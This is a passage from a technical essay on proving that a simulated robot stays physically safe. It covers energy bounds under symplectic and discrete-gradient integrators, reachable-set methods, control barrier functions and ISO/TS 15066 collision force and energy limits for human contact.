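$$V(q_1,q_2) = \tfrac12\left(q_1^2+q_2^2\right) + q_1^2 q_2 - \tfrac13 q_2^3$$

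The cubic terms give the bowl a triangular rim. The rim is lowest at its three corners, which are passes at an energy of 1/6. The part of the sublevel set around the centre is bounded for energies up to 1/6 and unbounded above that.

The implicit midpoint rule, which uses the force and velocity halfway between the old and the new state, leaves the height of the passes unchanged in $\tilde H$, as leapfrog does. Whether a start at energy 1/6 is safe therefore depends on whether the correction puts its modified energy above or below that height. To leading order,

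$$\tilde H = H + h^2 H_2, \qquad H_2 = \alpha\, p^{\top} V''\, p + \beta\, |\nabla V|^2$$

where the coefficients $\alpha$ of the curvature term and $\beta$ of the slope term depend on the integrator. The test that McLachlan and colleagues derive is a matter of sign. If $H_2$ is negative at every state with energy 1/6 except the passes themselves, then all these starts lie on bounded surfaces of $\tilde H$ for small enough steps. If $H_2$ is positive at any of them, that start lies on an open surface and can escape.

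| Integrator | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Starts at energy 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leapfrog, drift-kick-drift | $-1/24$ | $1/12$ | Safe near the centre, unsafe near the rim |
| Leapfrog, kick-drift-kick | $1/12$ | $-1/24$ | Safe only far enough from the centre |
| Implicit midpoint | $-1/24$ | $-1/24$ | All safe |

Under drift-kick-drift leapfrog, the particle that starts at rest near the rim can escape at any step size, because its slope term is always positive. Halving the step cuts the excess to a quarter but never removes it, and any excess makes escape possible.

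Lowering the starting energy does help. The correction is largest at the middle of each side of the triangle, where it is about $0.047h^2$. To leading order, starting states with energy that far below the barrier are safe. This margin is 0.3% of the barrier height at a step size of $h = 0.1$ and 7% at $h = 0.5$.

With the midpoint rule, the slope term always lowers $\tilde H$. The curvature term can raise it, because the surface bends downwards in one direction at points more than half a unit from the centre. McLachlan and colleagues therefore considered the worst direction of motion at every position in the bowl, and found that the sum of the two terms is never positive and is zero only at the passes.

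This result does not hold for every potential. The midpoint rule fails the test in the right-hand valley of $V(q) = -\tfrac12 q^2 - q^3 + q^4$, although $H_2$ exceeds zero there by only 5/12,288. It also fails if the region contains a lower pass or hilltop, because the slope is zero there and the curvature term is positive. McLachlan and colleagues constructed a seven-stage explicit method with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = -1/24$, which leaves only the helpful slope term. It takes more computation per step than leapfrog, which has three stages.

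The sign test also treats $\tilde H$ as exactly conserved, and McLachlan and colleagues say that they ignore the exponentially small errors. These errors hardly matter when the start has a comfortable margin below the barrier and the step is short. A start at the height of the barrier may have no margin to absorb even a tiny error, and with long steps the ignored terms are no longer small. In the Hénon–Heiles bowl, both leapfrog and the midpoint rule lose stability at a step of about 0.9, although an analysis of small motions around the resting points would allow leapfrog steps of up to 1.15 and midpoint steps of any length. McLachlan and colleagues think the ignored terms are probably responsible.

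Wan and Nave (2016), in *On the Arbitrarily Long-Term Stability of Conservative Methods*, simulate a system equivalent to a particle in a cubic potential, for which the midpoint rule passes the sign test. The particle starts less than two ten-millionths below the barrier, and the time step is 0.3, or about 0.8 when multiplied by the frequency of small oscillations. The particle escaped after going round once under leapfrog, and it also escaped under the midpoint rule, though later. The sign test guarantees safety only for small enough steps, and an engineer cannot use it to determine whether 0.3 is small enough.

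Wan and Nave's preferred integrator conserves $H$ itself, apart from rounding and solver errors. It kept the particle in the well for 50 million steps, with an energy error of about $10^{-12}$. Their proof resembles the first-exit argument and requires each step to be shorter than half the gap to the next piece. They estimate from the growth of the error that the method could run for about $7 \times 10^{16}$ steps before the particle might escape, or about two million years at a thousand steps per second.

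Some simulators restore the energy after each step by moving the state back to the correct energy surface. Wan and Nave warn that their result may not hold for these methods, because the combined step and correction might move the state too far. Requiring a margin below the barrier is simpler for a verifier than relying on the sign test or exact conservation.

### When there is no barrier

A body that slides freely on a level floor has the same potential energy everywhere. Its sublevel set limits its speed but includes every position on the floor, however far away. A finite horizon $T$ still gives a limit, because the speed can't exceed $\sqrt{2E/m}$:

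$$|q(T) - q(0)| \le T\sqrt{\frac{2E}{m}}$$

With half a joule of energy, a half-kilogram body can move at no more than 1.41 metres per second and travel no further than about 14 metres in 10 seconds. Over an eight-hour working day the limit is about 41 kilometres, which is too loose to be useful in a kitchen. If several bodies can exchange energy, the verifier has to assume that any one of them could end up with all of it, so the lightest body has the largest limits on speed and distance.

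The bound becomes much tighter if the model guarantees some friction. With a friction coefficient of at least 0.3, the same body uses up its half joule within 34 centimetres, whatever the horizon. An arm bolted to a bench can't drift away because its links have a fixed length, but an energy bound still limits which positions it can reach and how fast it can move.

### What the set leaves out

A sublevel set doesn't specify when a system will be in a given state. For a mass oscillating on a spring, the set always includes both ends of the swing, even though the mass is at each end only briefly. An engineer therefore can't use the set to show that a robot's hand will be elsewhere when a person walks past. The set doesn't specify the direction of motion either, because reversing every velocity leaves the energy unchanged. If it includes a ball rolling towards a person, it also includes the ball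 rolling away at the same speed.

Many states in the set may also be unreachable. Suppose two masses hang on separate, unconnected springs, each with half a joule of energy. The total is one joule, so the sublevel set includes states in which one mass has the whole joule and the other has none. The system never reaches those states because energy can't pass between the springs. The energy bound rules out any harmful state outside the set, but it doesn't show by itself whether the system can reach a harmful state inside it.

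### Tighter bounds and their cost

Other methods can recover some of this information. Jones and Peet (2019), in *Using SOS and Sublevel Set Volume Minimization*, replace the energy with a function $W(x,t)$ that may change over time. They look for one that is at most 1 at every allowed start and satisfies the dissipation inequality

$$\frac{\partial W}{\partial t} + \nabla W \cdot f(x,u,w) \le w^{\top} w$$

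Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state, $u$ is an input bounded at each moment, and $w$ is a disturbance bounded in total, with the integral of $w^{\top}w$ over the run at most $\gamma$. Every state reachable at time $T$ then satisfies $W(x,T) \le 1 + \gamma$. The energy bound is a special case, because for a frictionless system without inputs, the energy divided by its largest starting value meets these requirements.

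One of their examples is a frictionless oscillator, in units where its states move in circles around the origin. The starting states form a disc of radius 0.25, centred 0.5 from the origin. Two time units later, the reachable set is the same disc rotated about the origin, and the computed function defines a region that encloses it. The energy bound gives a disc of radius 0.75 around the origin, which has nine times the area of the reachable set.

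The difference mostly disappears if the claim covers every moment of a long run. In one full period, the small disc sweeps out a ring between radii 0.25 and 0.75, which is eight-ninths of the energy disc. So, at least for motion this simple, using energy alone may lose little when the claim is that a machine stays out of some region all day.

Jones and Peet search for $W$ among polynomials and replace each inequality with the requirement that some polynomial be a sum of squares, which a standard optimisation program can check. They recommend doing this over a bounded region of states. That region has to contain all reachable states, so the argument becomes circular again unless the region is large enough or a first-exit argument supports it. For the oscillator they chose a radius of 50, although no reachable state goes beyond 0.75.

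The exact reachable set is also a sublevel set, but of a function that is much harder to compute. Jones and Peet (2019) show in *Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds* that this function solves an optimal control problem in which the inputs are chosen to reach a given state. Their polynomial approximations lie provably above or below the function, which gives both an outer and an inner bound on the reachable set. An inner bound can show that a harmful state is reachable, which an upper limit on energy cannot do.

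The usual alternative is to solve for the function on a grid of states. Jones and Peet point out that this gives an approximation that isn't guaranteed to err on the safe side. The number of grid points also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *A Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Approach to Ellipsoidal Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2024) uses 80 grid points per dimension in its comparisons, which comes to 6,400 points for two state variables and 41 million for four. A seven-joint arm has 14 state variables, seven angles and seven speeds, and would need more than $10^{26}$ points. The paper's own method, which encloses the reachable set with ellipsoids, takes far less computation but applies to linear systems.

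Tools that propagate whole sets of states forward in time can handle larger systems. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) certifies that frequencies and voltages in a standard 39-bus power grid model stay within limits for every disturbance within given bounds. Earlier work reached 30-bus models, but without a safety filter in the loop. The 2026 proof holds only while the equations remain smooth, so it doesn't cover moments when a limiter switches on. An energy theorem is similarly limited when forces are abrupt.

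All of these methods work on the equations of motion and need no modified energy. The energy bound applies to the simulated steps, and extending it from a minute to a day takes little extra work. The bound's main weakness is inputs, because a run stays on its surface of constant energy only when the input is zero (*Symplectic Inductive Bias for Data-Driven Target Reachability in Hamiltonian Systems*, 2026).

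A control barrier function deals with inputs directly. It is a function $b$ of the state, with a safe set $b(x) \le 1$, that a controller uses to adjust commands so that the system stays inside the set. In *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, Liu (2025) requires that at least one permitted command make $b$ decrease wherever $b = 1$, and uses a solver to search this whole boundary for counterexamples. Liu reports verified safe regions larger than those from a sum-of-squares design.

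Energy by itself doesn't pass Liu's test. With the motors off, a frictionless machine's energy stays constant, and the motors can reduce it only while the machine moves. At the end of a swing the speed is zero, so no command can reduce the energy at that instant. A barrier function that passes the test has to combine position and velocity in some other way.

Even then, Liu's condition requires only that a good command exists at each boundary state, whereas a claim about every permitted action must hold even for the worst one. The filter of Albustami and colleagues addresses this difference by changing the agent's command whenever it would break the barrier condition. The proof then covers the agent and the filter together, so it does not hold without the filter.

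## Turning the energy bound into limits on speed and injury

Once an engineer knows where a robot's hand can go, they next need to find out how hard it can hit a person there. An energy bound limits how fast each object can move, and a collision model is used to calculate the force on the body from that speed.

### The top speed of one object

Suppose the total energy of the arm, the dishes and everything else in the model never exceeds $E$. One object of mass $m$ has the most kinetic energy when the potential energy is as low as possible and everything else stands still:

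$$\tfrac12 m v^2 \le E - V_{\min} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le \sqrt{\frac{2(E - V_{\min})}{m}}$$

$V_{\min}$ is the lowest potential energy that the whole system can reach. It can be set to zero for a body on a level floor, but it matters in a kitchen, where objects can fall. Suppose a one-kilogram jar rests on a shelf 1.5 metres above the floor. If the engineer measures height from the shelf, the jar's energy is zero, and a formula without $V_{\min}$ gives a top speed of zero. With $V_{\min}$ at minus 14.7 joules, the limit is 5.4 metres per second, the speed at which the jar would hit the floor.

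For a point on a robot arm, the mass in the formula is the effective mass, the mass that the arm presents along the direction of an impact. It depends on the joint angles:

$$\frac{1}{m_u} = u^{\top} J M^{-1} J^{\top} u$$

Here $u$ is the direction, $M$ describes the arm's inertia and $J$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the point. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the safety limits for robots that touch people, recommends this formula for estimating impacts. The formula also gives a strict bound on speed, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality an arm with kinetic energy $K$ cannot move the point along $u$ faster than $\sqrt{2K/m_u}$. A verifier can cover every reachable position by using the smallest effective mass among them.

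### Ten joules in a light object

A bound on total energy can allow very high speeds, because the lightest object might end up with all the energy. Ten joules can move a one-kilogram pan at 4.5 metres per second or a ten-gram bottle cap at 45 metres per second.

Whether something so light can receive so much energy depends on how the energy is transferred. If a one-kilogram body with 10 joules hits the resting cap head-on and no energy is lost to heat, the cap flies off at 8.9 metres per second with only 0.39 joules. With a 100-gram object between them to transmit the impact, the cap gets 1.1 joules. A compressed spring is far more effective, and a light one can give the cap nearly all of its stored energy.

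The verifier can bound each object separately when energy cannot pass between them, as with two masses on unconnected springs. It can also do this for an object that can only fall. Whatever the object's mass, its speed after a drop of height $d$ is at most $\sqrt{2gd}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. A bottle cap that falls off a one-metre counter lands at 4.4 metres per second with about a tenth of a joule. For an object that a gripper pushes, the verifier needs a limit on the work done on that object. A push of at most 20 newtons over at most five centimetres adds no more than one joule.

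A controller can enforce the bound on the robot itself. *Limiting Kinetic Energy Through Control Barrier Functions* (Califano, Logmans and Roozing, 2024) presents a filter that changes motor commands as little as necessary to keep a seven-joint arm's kinetic energy below a cap. Capping kinetic energy avoids the problem that total energy had with Liu's barrier test, because a robot at the cap must be moving, so sufficiently strong motors can always brake it.

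The cap doesn't cover objects the robot has thrown. It can also fail if someone pushes the arm and the filter has no measurement of the push. Califano and colleagues show that the kinetic energy can then settle above the cap by an amount equal to the power of the push divided by the filter's gain. With a gain of 10 per second, a steady five-watt push would add half a joule.

### A collision as two masses and a spring

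The usual reference for acceptable contact is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work next to people. Most of its requirements are now in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current safety standard for robot applications. According to Zanella and colleagues, the contact limits moved unchanged into an annex. ISO labels this annex informative, meaning it is guidance, not a requirement. The standard covers workplaces with working adults and excludes consumer products and service robots, so an engineer building a home kitchen robot can borrow the limits but can't claim that the standard covers the robot.

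The underlying model reduces a collision to two masses and a spring. The robot has effective mass $m_R$ and speed $v_0$. The body part has effective mass $m_H$ and is at rest. The spring between them, with stiffness $k$, represents the soft tissue. As it compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed $v_*$. At that moment the compression and the force are greatest. Momentum is conserved, so

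$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\,v_0$$

The kinetic energy lost up to this point is now in the tissue:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v_0^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R+m_H)\,v_*^2 = \tfrac12\,\mu\,v_0^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

A spring under a force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. If $F_{\max}$ is the largest acceptable force, the tissue may store at most $U = F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed and kinetic energy before impact:

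$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2U}{\mu}} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}, \qquad K_{\max} = \left(1 + \frac{m_R}{m_H}\right)U$$

In Zanella and colleagues' version, the last form of the speed formula lacks the factor of two and has $U$ outside the square root, a misprint that gives the wrong units.

If the body part is trapped against a table, it can't move away, so all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into the tissue. This is the same as making $m_H$ infinite, so $\mu$ becomes $m_R$ and $K_{\max}$ falls to $U$.

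ISO/TS 15066 derives the same limits by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues point out that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any rebound.

### The limits for a hand

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurance, gives a force limit of 140 newtons for a clamped hand and 280 newtons for a brief, free impact. It also lists a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the same force and stiffness, and an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand. The example robot here is the seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm. Zanella and colleagues put its effective mass at about 5.5 kilograms without a payload, using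 the ISO/TS 15066 rule of half the moving mass plus the payload.

| Contact with the hand | Force limit | Energy in tissue | Robot's kinetic energy | Robot's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, brief impact | 280 N | 0.52 J | 5.4 J | 1.39 m/s |
| Clamped | 140 N | 0.13 J | 0.13 J | 0.22 m/s |

The permitted kinetic energy is about 41 times lower for a clamped hand than for one that is free to move. Halving the force limit accounts for a factor of four, and the clamped hand's inability to move away accounts for the rest. DGUV allows a short initial peak up to the doubled limit even in a clamped contact. On that reading, the permitted energy is 0.52 joules and the permitted speed is 0.43 metres per second, as long as the force then drops below 140 newtons.

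Zanella and colleagues criticise the specification for keeping the hand's mass at 0.6 kilograms in sustained contact, even when the hand is trapped. That mass gives a speed limit of 0.69 metres per second, at which the model predicts a peak force of about 450 newtons if the hand is trapped.

Their own results imply a limit of about 2.0 metres per second for this arm and a free hand, which corresponds to a peak force of 400 newtons. That force fits DGUV's pressure limit for the back of the dominant hand, 200 newtons per square centimetre, if the limit is doubled and applied over one square centimetre. But DGUV requires a contact to respect both the pressure limit and the force limit, so the lower speed in the table applies.

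Other parts of the body have very different energy limits. The face is as stiff as the hand but has a force limit of only 65 newtons, which gives an energy limit of 0.028 joules. The abdomen's force limit of 110 newtons is also lower than the hand's, but the abdomen is soft enough to take 0.61 joules when clamped.

The model is simple, and its predictions can differ from the forces measured in tests on people. *A design metric for safety assessment of industrial robot design* (Vemula, Matthias and Ahmad, 2018) lists the peak forces from five pendulum impacts on a volunteer's fixed arm. The pendulum weighed 4.16 or 8.65 kilograms and moved at 0.64 to 0.94 metres per second. With the standard stiffness values, the two-mass formula predicts forces between 8% too low and 38% too high. An 8% error in force corresponds to an error of about 16% in energy, so a verifier needs a margin even for blunt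 impacts on ordinary tissue.

The limits are often cautious for real robots. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022) measured 2,250 collisions between three robots and a device that imitates the back of a hand in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*. In some cases, a robot could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and stay within the force limits. They also added a soft cover to the model as a second spring. The cover can store 0.38 joules before it is fully flattened, on top of the 0.13 joules that the clamped hand may absorb. For the larger of their two collaborative robots, the cover doubles the permitted speed from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second.

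### Contact area and the rate of delivery

Energy alone doesn't predict pain. Zanella and colleagues illustrate this with a needle and a foam ball, which can deliver the same energy. The needle concentrates the force on a tiny area, producing a pressure above 1,000 newtons per square centimetre, whereas the ball's pressure stays below 50.

The effect occurs even when the contact area is much larger than a needle's point. DGUV's pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 newtons per square centimetre. A force of 95 newtons spread evenly over half a square centimetre reaches that limit. At the same stiffness, the tissue then stores 0.06 joules, less than half of what the force limit alone would allow.

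*From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes two impacts that illustrate the difference between force and pressure. In both, a pendulum of about 16.5 kilograms struck a volunteer. The first impact, at roughly 8 joules, produced a force of 928 newtons, a peak pressure of 80 newtons per square centimetre and a pain rating of 3. The second, at roughly 10 joules, produced a force of only 292 newtons, but a peak pressure of 366 newtons per square centimetre and a pain rating of 4.

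The published limits don't cover sharp objects, but a robot can pick up a knife, and its energy is the same whether or not it holds one. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots, who asked whether a force-limited robot is still acceptable if it handles a knife.

The time over which the energy arrives matters too. Vemula and colleagues argue that a given energy does more harm if it passes through the same area in a shorter time. They propose to measure severity by power flux density:

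$$W = \frac{F\,\dot\delta}{A}$$

where $\dot\delta$ is the rate at which the tissue deforms and $A$ is the contact area. Behrens and Elkmann reported preliminary support for this. In their injury tests, power density seemed to be the only measure whose threshold didn't depend on the shape of the impactor.

Light objects are again a problem here. In the two-mass model, 0.13 joules produces the same 140-newton peak force in a clamped hand whether the robot arm or the bottle cap delivers it. But the force peaks after $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{m/k}$, which is about 14 milliseconds for the arm and 0.6 for the cap. The cap delivers the same energy more than 20 times as fast, and probably through a smaller area.

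### Pain, injury and thin data

The pressure and force limits come from different sources. DGUV explains that the pressure limits come from tests on 100 volunteers and are set at the third quartile of the pressures at which they first felt pain, so three-quarters of them felt pain at or below the limit. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and concern injuries milder than level 1, the lowest level of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The 140-newton limit for the hand is therefore not a measured pain threshold, although Zanella and colleagues treat it as one.

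In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the specification's limits preliminary and propose replacements based on measurements. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 places on the body, using a slow press for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, and increased the load until it became slightly painful. For blunt contact with the back of the hand, they suggest limits of 150 newtons for clamping and 250 for impact, close to the existing values. For the abdominal muscle, they suggest 60 and 90 newtons, whereas the specification allows 110 and 220. With the standard stiffness, the permitted energy in a brief impact to the abdomen would fall from 2.4 joules to 0.4.

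This gap may be partly because the old force limits aim to prevent injury and the new ones to prevent pain. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force or pressure at which pain begins. In the spring model, three times the force means nine times the energy, so whether a designer chooses to prevent pain or injury can matter more than any refinement of the mechanics. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* bases that choice on how likely a collision is.

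Pain limits should also prevent injury if pain always comes first. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023), in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*, note that nobody had verified this. They struck 22 volunteers at four places on the hand and arm, increasing the impacts over several weeks until a bruise or swelling appeared. Pain limits gave suitable protection, but not at every place. Behrens and Elkmann had found some pain thresholds above the injury thresholds in preliminary results, and warned that visual examination misses some injuries that magnetic resonance imaging can detect.

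Data on injury thresholds expressed directly as energy are even scarcer. Zanella and colleagues report that they come mainly from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Such data can help predict skull fractures but provide little information about bruises on living people. ISO's draft technical report, *Safety of machinery* (2025), includes energy limits alongside limits on force and pressure, but it went back to the committee before publication.

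### The case for an energy budget

Despite these weaknesses, energy is a practical quantity to limit because the verifier needs to know very little about the collision. By the formula for $K_{\max}$, the permitted kinetic energy is never less than $U$. So if every moving object has at most $U$ of kinetic energy, the peak force on a resting body part stays within its limit in the two-mass model. This holds for any effective mass and direction of impact, whether or not the body part is trapped. To calculate $U$, the verifier needs only the force limit and the stiffness of the tissue.

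Methods based on speed also need the arm's effective mass. The specification's rule for estimating it is usually cautious, but Zanella and colleagues warn that in some arm positions the true effective mass is larger than the rule estimates, so the permitted speed is too high. A bound on the arm's kinetic energy avoids this error.

Energy may also be a more consistent measure of severe injury. Zanella and colleagues cite skull tests in which the energy needed for a fracture varied less with the loading rate than peak force and stress did.

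Zanella and colleagues object that treating every body part as trapped overestimates the risk and slows robots unnecessarily. In their comparison, always assuming clamping and using the specification's effective mass cuts the average permitted speed near hands to 14% of what a robot with full information could use. Also assuming that the robot might hit a face limits the Panda arm to 0.10 metres per second.

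Such a budget would be impossible to keep as a limit on the whole system, because a bottle cap that falls 30 centimetres exceeds the 0.028 joules for a clamped face. The budget is more useful as a separate limit for each object that can reach a person, together with a minimum contact area. Engineers can provide that area by rounding edges, adding padding and keeping knives out of the gripper.

The budget also excludes the person's own energy. If someone moves a hand at one metre per second into the stationary Panda arm, the tissue absorbs 0.27 joules, even though the robot has no kinetic energy. That energy is within the limit for a free impact but twice the limit for a clamped hand.

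### Harm that takes almost no energy

A robot can obey the strictest contact limit and still start a fire. Pressing a button with a force of two newtons over three millimetres takes 0.006 joules, less than a quarter of the clamped limit for a face. But if the button turns on a two-kilowatt heater under a plastic bowl, the heater releases 2,000 joules every second.

Opening a stiff valve takes more work, but a cap on kinetic energy doesn't prevent it either. An arm that turns the valve very slowly has almost no kinetic energy at any moment, but its motors do work throughout the movement. A limit on total work would eventually stop the arm, but a limit low enough to stop it before the valve opens would also keep the robot from lifting many plates.

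Including the released energy would make the bound too loose to exclude anything that matters. A kilogram of cooking gas holds nearly 50 million joules of chemical energy. With that much in $E - V_{\min}$, the bound would allow a one-kilogram pan to move at up to about ten kilometres per second.

Some loads are dangerous even when no switch or valve releases energy. In the introduction to its 2025 standard, ISO contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of tissues. The standard excludes the hazards of handling molten metals, acids and similar loads.

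For these cases, the engineer has to add states such as "the gas valve is open" to the harmful set $B$. The engineer can then prove that the hand never reaches the valve, or that a locked cover withstands the largest force the arm can apply. The proof covers only the valves and switches in the world model, and someone has to know what each of them does.

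## Accounting for the energy the agent puts in

An energy limit protects a hand only if the agent cannot push the energy above it. Conservation of the modified energy does not prevent the agent from doing so, because it assumes that forces come from one fixed energy function, and a motor's force depends on the agent's commands. If the one-kilogram mass on its spring starts with half a joule of energy and the agent pushes with one newton, always in the direction of motion, each swing reaches two centimetres further than the one before. Even without numerical error, the energy reaches about 27 joules after ten seconds.

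### From conservation to a balance

If the motors apply forces $u$ to parts that move at velocities $y$, they deliver the power $y^{\top}u$. For a robot arm, $u$ contains the motor torques and $y$ the joint speeds. The energy at the end of the horizon is then

$$H(T) = H(0) + \int_0^T y^{\top}u\,dt - \text{losses}$$

Friction only removes energy, so the total cannot rise by more than the work the motors do. This property is called passivity. *Energy-Preserving and Passivity-Consistent Numerical Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems* (Celledoni and Høiseth, 2017) defines a system as passive if it has a stored quantity that is never negative and never grows faster than $y^{\top}u$. For a machine, the stored quantity is its energy, measured from its lowest possible value, and $y^{\top}u$ is the power the motors supply. A passive system can therefore never give out more energy than it has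 received plus what it had stored at the start.

The first-exit argument for reachable states still works if the verifier leaves room for the work. With $E_0$ as the highest starting energy, $E_1$ as the outer level and $W_{\max}$ as the most work the agent can do within the horizon, the condition becomes

$$E_0 + W_{\max} + \text{numerical errors} \le E_1$$

The verifier therefore needs a simulator that respects the balance and a limit on $W_{\max}$.

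### An exact balance for simulated steps

If the simulator breaks the balance, the agent can gain energy without doing any work for it. Celledoni and Høiseth show how to build a simulator that keeps the balance exactly, at any step size. They start from equations of motion in the form

$$\dot x = A(x)\,\nabla H(x) + G(x)\,u, \qquad y = G(x)^{\top}\nabla H(x)$$

Here $x$ contains the positions and momenta, and $G$ describes where the motors act. The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, so $v^{\top}Av = 0$ for every vector $v$. The first term therefore moves energy around without changing the total.

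The simulator replaces the gradient $\nabla H$ with a discrete gradient $\bar\nabla H$, which depends on both the current state $x_n$ and the next state $x_{n+1}$. It has to equal the ordinary gradient when the two states coincide, and it has to satisfy

$$\bar\nabla H^{\top}(x_{n+1} - x_n) = H(x_{n+1}) - H(x_n)$$

One way to obtain it is to average the ordinary gradient along the straight line between the two states. The simulated step is then

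$$\frac{x_{n+1} - x_n}{h} = A\,\bar\nabla H + G\,u, \qquad y = G^{\top}\bar\nabla H$$

with $A$ and $G$ evaluated, for instance, halfway between the states. Multiplying the first equation by $h\,\bar\nabla H^{\top}$ turns the left side into the energy difference. On the right, the term with $A$ vanishes because $A$ is skew-symmetric. What remains is the discrete balance:

$$H(x_{n+1}) - H(x_n) = h\,y^{\top}u$$

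The velocity $y$ in this formula is an average over the step. Using the velocity at the start of the step instead gives a slightly wrong amount of work. For a machine described by positions and momenta, $hy$ is the change in position, so the work in one step is $u^{\top}(q_{n+1} - q_n)$, or force times distance.

In one test, Celledoni and Høiseth simulated a spinning rigid body under active control, with a time step of 0.5. The change in energy matched the work done by the controller to machine precision. *Structure-Preserving Time Discretization of Port-Hamiltonian Systems via Discrete Gradient Pairs* (Schulze, 2023) extends the construction to equations in which a state-dependent mass matrix multiplies the rates of change. Its energy balance also includes friction, as a loss term that is never negative.

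Celledoni and Høiseth prove that Runge–Kutta methods cannot satisfy the balance in general. This large family includes many common integrators, such as Euler's method and the implicit midpoint rule. Their proof uses an artificial system with energy $H = p - F(q)$, in which the position advances by exactly $h$ per step. To keep the balance, the momentum must change by $F(q_{n+1}) - F(q_n)$ plus the input's contribution. But a Runge–Kutta method only samples the slope of $F$ at a few points, and no fixed set of sample points gives the exact difference for every function $F$.

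The consequences can be visible in the motion. Celledoni and Høiseth also simulated a pendulum that starts with enough energy to swing over the top while a weak controller slows it down. With a time step of 0.5, the implicit midpoint rule gave the wrong number of full turns before the pendulum settled, while the discrete-gradient method's result was hard to distinguish from the exact solution. In a robot joint with a cable running through it, the number of turns could determine whether the cable tears.

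As with implicit symplectic methods, the computer has to solve an equation at every step, and any error the solver leaves becomes an error in the energy accounting.

### Symplectic simulators with a changing input

Kotyczka and Lefèvre (2018), in *Discrete-time port-Hamiltonian systems*, start from symplectic integrators instead. They distinguish the stored energy, which is the change in $H$ over a step, from the supplied energy, which is the work the simulator computes from its approximations of force and velocity. The two are equal in the exact equations, but the paper's definition lets them differ in each step by at most the integrator's error, which is of size $h^{r+1}$ for a method of order $r$. Within this framework, the two agree exactly only for Gauss–Legendre methods, of which the implicit midpoint rule is the simplest, and only if the energy is a quadratic function of the state,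 as it is for an ideal spring.

An exact energy balance does not guarantee that the energy is correct. Kotyczka and Lefèvre pushed a simulated spring for two time units. Under the Gauss–Legendre methods, the stored energy matched the supplied energy, but both differed from the true value by an amount that depended on the step size. The simulated mass moved slightly differently from a real one, so the same push did a slightly different amount of work.

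Leapfrog does not keep an exact balance, and a verifier needs to know how far its errors can add up. A digital controller normally holds each command constant until the next decision. During that interval the force $u_k$ acts like an extra, constant gravity, so the energy theorem applies to the function $H - u_k^{\top}q$. At the next decision the function changes and the theorem has to start again. Over interval $k$,

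$$H_{k+1} - H_k = u_k^{\top}(q_{k+1} - q_k) + e_k, \qquad |e_k| \le C h^r$$

if one ignores the exponentially small drift. The constant $C$ has to cover every permitted command. After $N$ decisions, the energy can differ from the initial energy plus the work by up to $N C h^r$.

This worst-case error grows quickly with the number of decisions. An agent that makes 50 decisions per second makes 1.44 million in an eight-hour day. For the half-joule spring with a step of a hundredth of a second, leapfrog's energy band is about 0.00125 joules wide. If every decision added that much, the total error would be 1,800 joules. Reducing it to a tenth of the starting energy would require steps of about 53 microseconds.

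For a spring, the errors actually cancel. The following derivation does not come from a published source, but it needs only the definition of drift-kick-drift leapfrog. In units where the mass and the stiffness are one, let $q_{1/2}$ be the position after the first half-step and $\tau$ the step length. The agent's force $u$ stays constant during the step, so

$$p' - p = \tau(u - q_{1/2}), \qquad q' - q = \tfrac{\tau}{2}(p + p')$$

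Multiplying the two equations gives the change in kinetic energy:

$$\tfrac12(p'^2 - p^2) = (u - q_{1/2})(q' - q)$$

The potential energy changes by $\tfrac12(q + q')(q' - q)$. The average position $\tfrac12(q+q')$ is not quite $q_{1/2}$, but exceeds it by $\tfrac{\tau}{4}(p' - p)$. Adding the two changes in energy gives

$$H' - H = u(q' - q) + \tfrac{\tau^2}{8}\left(p'^2 - p^2\right)$$

The error term contains the momentum before and after the step, and it does not contain the force. When the verifier adds up all the steps, every intermediate momentum appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With $W$ as the total work, this leaves

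$$H_N - H_0 = W + \tfrac{\tau^2}{8}\left(p_N^2 - p_0^2\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.1$, the simulated energy can exceed the initial energy plus the agent's work by at most 0.25% of the final kinetic energy, no matter how many decisions the agent makes or what they are. In the kick-drift-kick form, the agent's work is multiplied by $1 - \tau^2/4$, and the remaining error is $\tfrac{\tau^2}{8}(q_N^2 - q_0^2)$.

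The cancellation can fail when the stiffness varies from place to place. Repeating the derivation for a general potential $V$ and mass $m$, to leading order in the step, gives some terms that cancel and one that need not:

$$\frac{h^2}{6m}\int V''(q)\,u\,dq$$

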